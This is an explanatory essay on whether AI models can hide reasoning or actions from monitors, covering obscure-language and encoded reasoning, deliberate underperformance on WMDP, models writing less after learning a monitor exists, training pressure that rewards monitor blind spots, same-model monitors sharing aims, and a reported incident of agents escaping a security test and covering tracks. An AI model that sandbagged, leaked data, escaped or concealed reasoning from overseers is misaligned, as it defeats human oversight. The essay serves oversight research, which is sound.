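Many of the experiments on languages and encodings measured refusal training, which matters much less for a scheming model than for an attacker, because a model pursuing its own plan doesn't have to send itself a request that it might refuse. The risk depends on whether somebody can follow the model's reasoning or notice what it does. Earlier results on this are mixed. Probes worked on ciphers that a model had learned to read, but labelled features often missed Serbian written in Cyrillic.

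An agent's actions are harder to disguise than its reasoning. It might plan in Amharic, but it still has to run an ordinary command to delete a file. In one experiment, OpenAI gave Astra a coding task along with secret instructions to break out of a restricted environment. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning missed some of the successful escapes, while one that also saw its actions caught every one.

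Unusual text can also attract attention. In another test, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol leaked confidential figures while working on a legitimate task. Astra usually put the figures in an obvious encoding such as Base64, while Sol was subtler. A monitor that saw only the models' actions caught Astra more often than it caught Sol. Although the test involved hiding a message rather than a computation, it suggests that encoding is a poor way to hide something from a monitor that treats the encoding itself as a warning sign.

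Deliberate underperformance is much harder to catch because the model doesn't have to do anything suspicious. OpenAI instructed both models to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which has access to the whole record, caught almost none from either model.

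Specialist subjects are more worrying than obscure languages in one respect, because a wrong answer about a pathogen can look like an honest mistake and few people are qualified to tell the difference. Developers also use tests of specialist knowledge to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that hid its ability could end up with weaker ones.

### Control over written reasoning

In March 2026, the evidence on steering was reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes tests of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain words or adding a given word to every sentence. The score was the share of reasoning texts that followed the instruction.

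Scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models generally understood the task and often noted in their reasoning that they were failing at it, but still failed. Larger models did somewhat better, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell by more than a factor of ten in one version of Olmo 3 during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

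OpenAI acknowledged that following a user's instruction is only a stand-in for what a scheming model would do. A model might control its reasoning better when this served its own aims, or control properties of its reasoning that the tests didn't include. The study was meant partly to give early warning if newer models got better at controlling their reasoning.

Six months later, newer models were better at controlling their written reasoning. When the reasoning ran to 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed instructions about it 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. In UK AISI's own test, the figures were 48% for Sol and 93% for Astra. Control still declined as the reasoning got longer. Tomek Korbak, who co-wrote the March study, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend, according to the newsletter Transformer.

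Choosing which language to reason in is a more specific skill, and the available evidence comes from weaker models. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked models to think in Bengali or Yoruba, at most about 20% of the reasoning was in that language. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, gave Greek questions to open models from three companies, and none of 1,000 reasoning texts was in Greek. After training on about 118,000 examples, half of them with written reasoning, the models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time, but they followed an instruction to think in English less than half the time. The language these models reason in seems to be mostly a habit from training that they can't change at will. Astra may well be better at this, since it has much more control over other properties of its reasoning.

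A model can also control its text without controlling its computation. In one example from OpenAI, Astra had to answer a trivia question while thinking about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. The description probably didn't help it find the answer. Astra seems to have done that internally, as one would expect with a question that needs only recall.

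To test whether Astra could hide reasoning that it had to write down, OpenAI asked it to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems during a programming task. The problems normally took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. It solved some of them, but a monitor told to look for irrelevant mathematics detected this every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

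That conclusion is plausible but not certain. Astra can underperform on request without detection, so its failure in a test of concealment is weaker evidence than the same failure from a model that couldn't underperform undetected. OpenAI also tested a particular kind of concealment, and a model might fail at that kind but succeed at another. Still, the result suggests a practical limit on concealment, since Astra can apparently hide only what it can do without writing. On mathematics, that limit grew more than eightfold between Sol and Astra.

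### Whether a model would know what is unwatched

A model could learn about weaknesses in its oversight from its training data, which may include published research on low-resource languages, or from its instructions. OpenAI tested the second possibility by telling Astra to attack a decoy server. When the instructions didn't mention a monitor, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When Astra received a message that such a monitor was present and couldn't see Astra's actions, it wrote much less, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Nobody had told Astra to evade the monitor. At the highest reasoning settings, some successful attacks involved no written reasoning at all.

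This is the closest evidence that a model will move away from a channel when it learns that someone is watching that channel. But on the WMDP test, telling Astra about the monitor made little difference unless the researchers also asked it to avoid detection. The researchers also told Astra to attack at the start of the decoy experiment, because it rarely attacked otherwise.

Astra responded by writing less, not by switching to an obscure language. Using a rare language or cipher makes a model less accurate and may look strange in an English conversation. Reasoning silently avoids both problems on any task the model can do without writing. As models get better at silent reasoning, a scheming model has less reason to use a language like Amharic, at least for short tasks. It would be more tempted to use obscure text on long tasks, which still require writing.

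A model would find it harder to learn about a developer's internal tools. For example, the features that miss Serbian Cyrillic vary between sparse autoencoders, and a model would have little way to know which they are without access to the autoencoder in use or its results. This is one reason for developers to keep such information out of training data.

### How training could favour what monitors miss

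A model wouldn't need to know about a blind spot if training rewarded it for using one. Suppose that a developer rewards a model for completing tasks and penalises it whenever a monitor flags its reasoning. For each way of behaving, the average reward is

reward = T − λp

where T is how often the behaviour completes the task, p is how often the monitor flags it, and λ is the size of the penalty. The table uses invented figures for a model that can work honestly, cheat in ordinary English or cheat in a form that the monitor reads badly. Honest work succeeds 40% of the time and the monitor never flags it. Cheating in English always succeeds, but the monitor flags it 90% of the time. Cheating in the obscure form succeeds 70% of the time, because the model is less able there, and the monitor flags it 30% of the time.

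| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty of 0.8 | Penalty of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cheating in English | 1.00 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| Cheating in the obscure form | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Cheating in English earns the most reward when there is no penalty, but cheating in the obscure form earns the most when the penalty is 0.8. Training would then push the model towards the obscure form even if the model had no hidden aims and didn't know a monitor existed. A larger penalty makes honest work the best choice, but only because the monitor catches some cheating in the obscure form. If it caught none, cheating in that form would earn 0.70 whatever the penalty, and raising the penalty would only make cheating in English less attractive.

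The argument depends on the model trying the obscure form at least occasionally, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does. A model that never reasons in Greek is never rewarded for it, which gives some protection against a drift into rare languages. But a habit acquired another way could last. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a model to reason in Greek and found that further reinforcement learning for correct answers barely changed the habit.

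*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* rewarded open models for both completing a task and satisfying a monitor. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while they continued to misbehave, but probes on their activations still detected the misbehaviour.

This suggests that developers should keep some detectors out of training. The reward depended on what the text monitor detected, so training did not directly favour hiding the misbehaviour from a probe. If a developer also penalised the model whenever the probe flagged it, training would favour activations that the probe didn't flag. The model might become honest, or it might learn to represent the misbehaviour in a way that the probe missed, and the probe's score wouldn't show which had happened.

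A model's written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring even if developers don't penalize it during training. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, but Astra's control over that reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, along with its ability to work without writing. OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

### A monitor built from the same model

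The strongest reply to these concerns is that a developer can use a copy of the model as the monitor. If the model can reason in Amharic or a private cipher, its copy can too, so the monitor could read any text the model understood, even if few people could. This would also satisfy Wei and colleagues' principle that a safeguard should be as capable as the model it guards.

A second copy of the model is a good monitor against an attacker, because it can read whatever the attacker sends and has no reason to help. Running it on every conversation could roughly double the computing bill, but a developer could reserve it for text that cheaper monitors flag as unusual. OpenAI mostly used older models as monitors in the tests for Astra's card. Its main comparison of how much Astra's reasoning revealed used GPT-5.6 Sol, so a copy of Astra might have detected more.

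However, a copy that can read a text may still misjudge it. If a model recognizes harm poorly in Yoruba, its copy will too, and may approve the model's harmful answer. An argument that persuades the model that an action is acceptable may also persuade the copy. *A False Average* (2026) reports that a probe on a monitor model's activations separated disguised cheating from honest work much better than the monitor's own verdicts did, although the reason is unclear.

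If a model is scheming, a copy used to monitor it may share its aims. The copy could understand a harmful plan and still report that nothing was wrong. Developers can test for this by planting harmful examples in several languages and checking whether the copy reports them. But the copy might recognise the test and behave well until it ends. In a simulation of ordinary programming work, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

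A monitor from another developer is less likely than a copy of the model to share the model's errors or aims, but it may be unable to read an unusual cipher. The copy could translate unusual text into English for the other monitor to judge, but a copy with hidden aims could leave out the harmful part. A developer could have a human translator check a small random sample if the text is in a human language, but there may be nobody else who can read a private cipher.

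A copy of the model that reads only text also cannot inspect reasoning that the model never wrote down, because that requires access to the model's activations. Natural language autoencoders come close to providing this access, but their output contains false claims, which limits what a reviewer can conclude from it.

### Whether anyone has seen it happen

Neither OpenAI's reports on Astra nor press accounts of its recent security incidents describe a model that deliberately moved harmful reasoning into an obscure language or code. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text. It also says that most of its findings on evasion come from tests that instructed the model to evade.

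In the best-known real incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They tried to cover their tracks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*. But their reasoning was still readable enough to be important evidence. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside investigation, said the investigation would have been much harder without the record of that reasoning.

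That is reassuring about those agents, but less so about later models. OpenAI's assessment, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. If models became better at hiding their reasoning, people would also be less likely to find examples of it.

A model's reasoning can be strange without concealing anything. UK AISI found that Astra writes more tersely than earlier models and uses unclear phrases more often, although its reasoning is still mostly understandable. This could be a side effect of training for efficiency, just as Claude Opus 4.6's switches into Russian were probably a side effect of its training data.

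Researchers could distinguish deliberate routing from such accidents by varying what they tell a model about its monitor. They would give it the same tasks each time but randomly tell it either that the monitor reads only English or that it reads every language the model knows. An accidental habit should appear equally often in both groups. If the model used other languages more when it believed the monitor couldn't read them, and mainly on tasks where it had something to hide, that would be strong evidence of intent. Astra's reaction in the decoy experiment shows that a model can respond to this kind of information.
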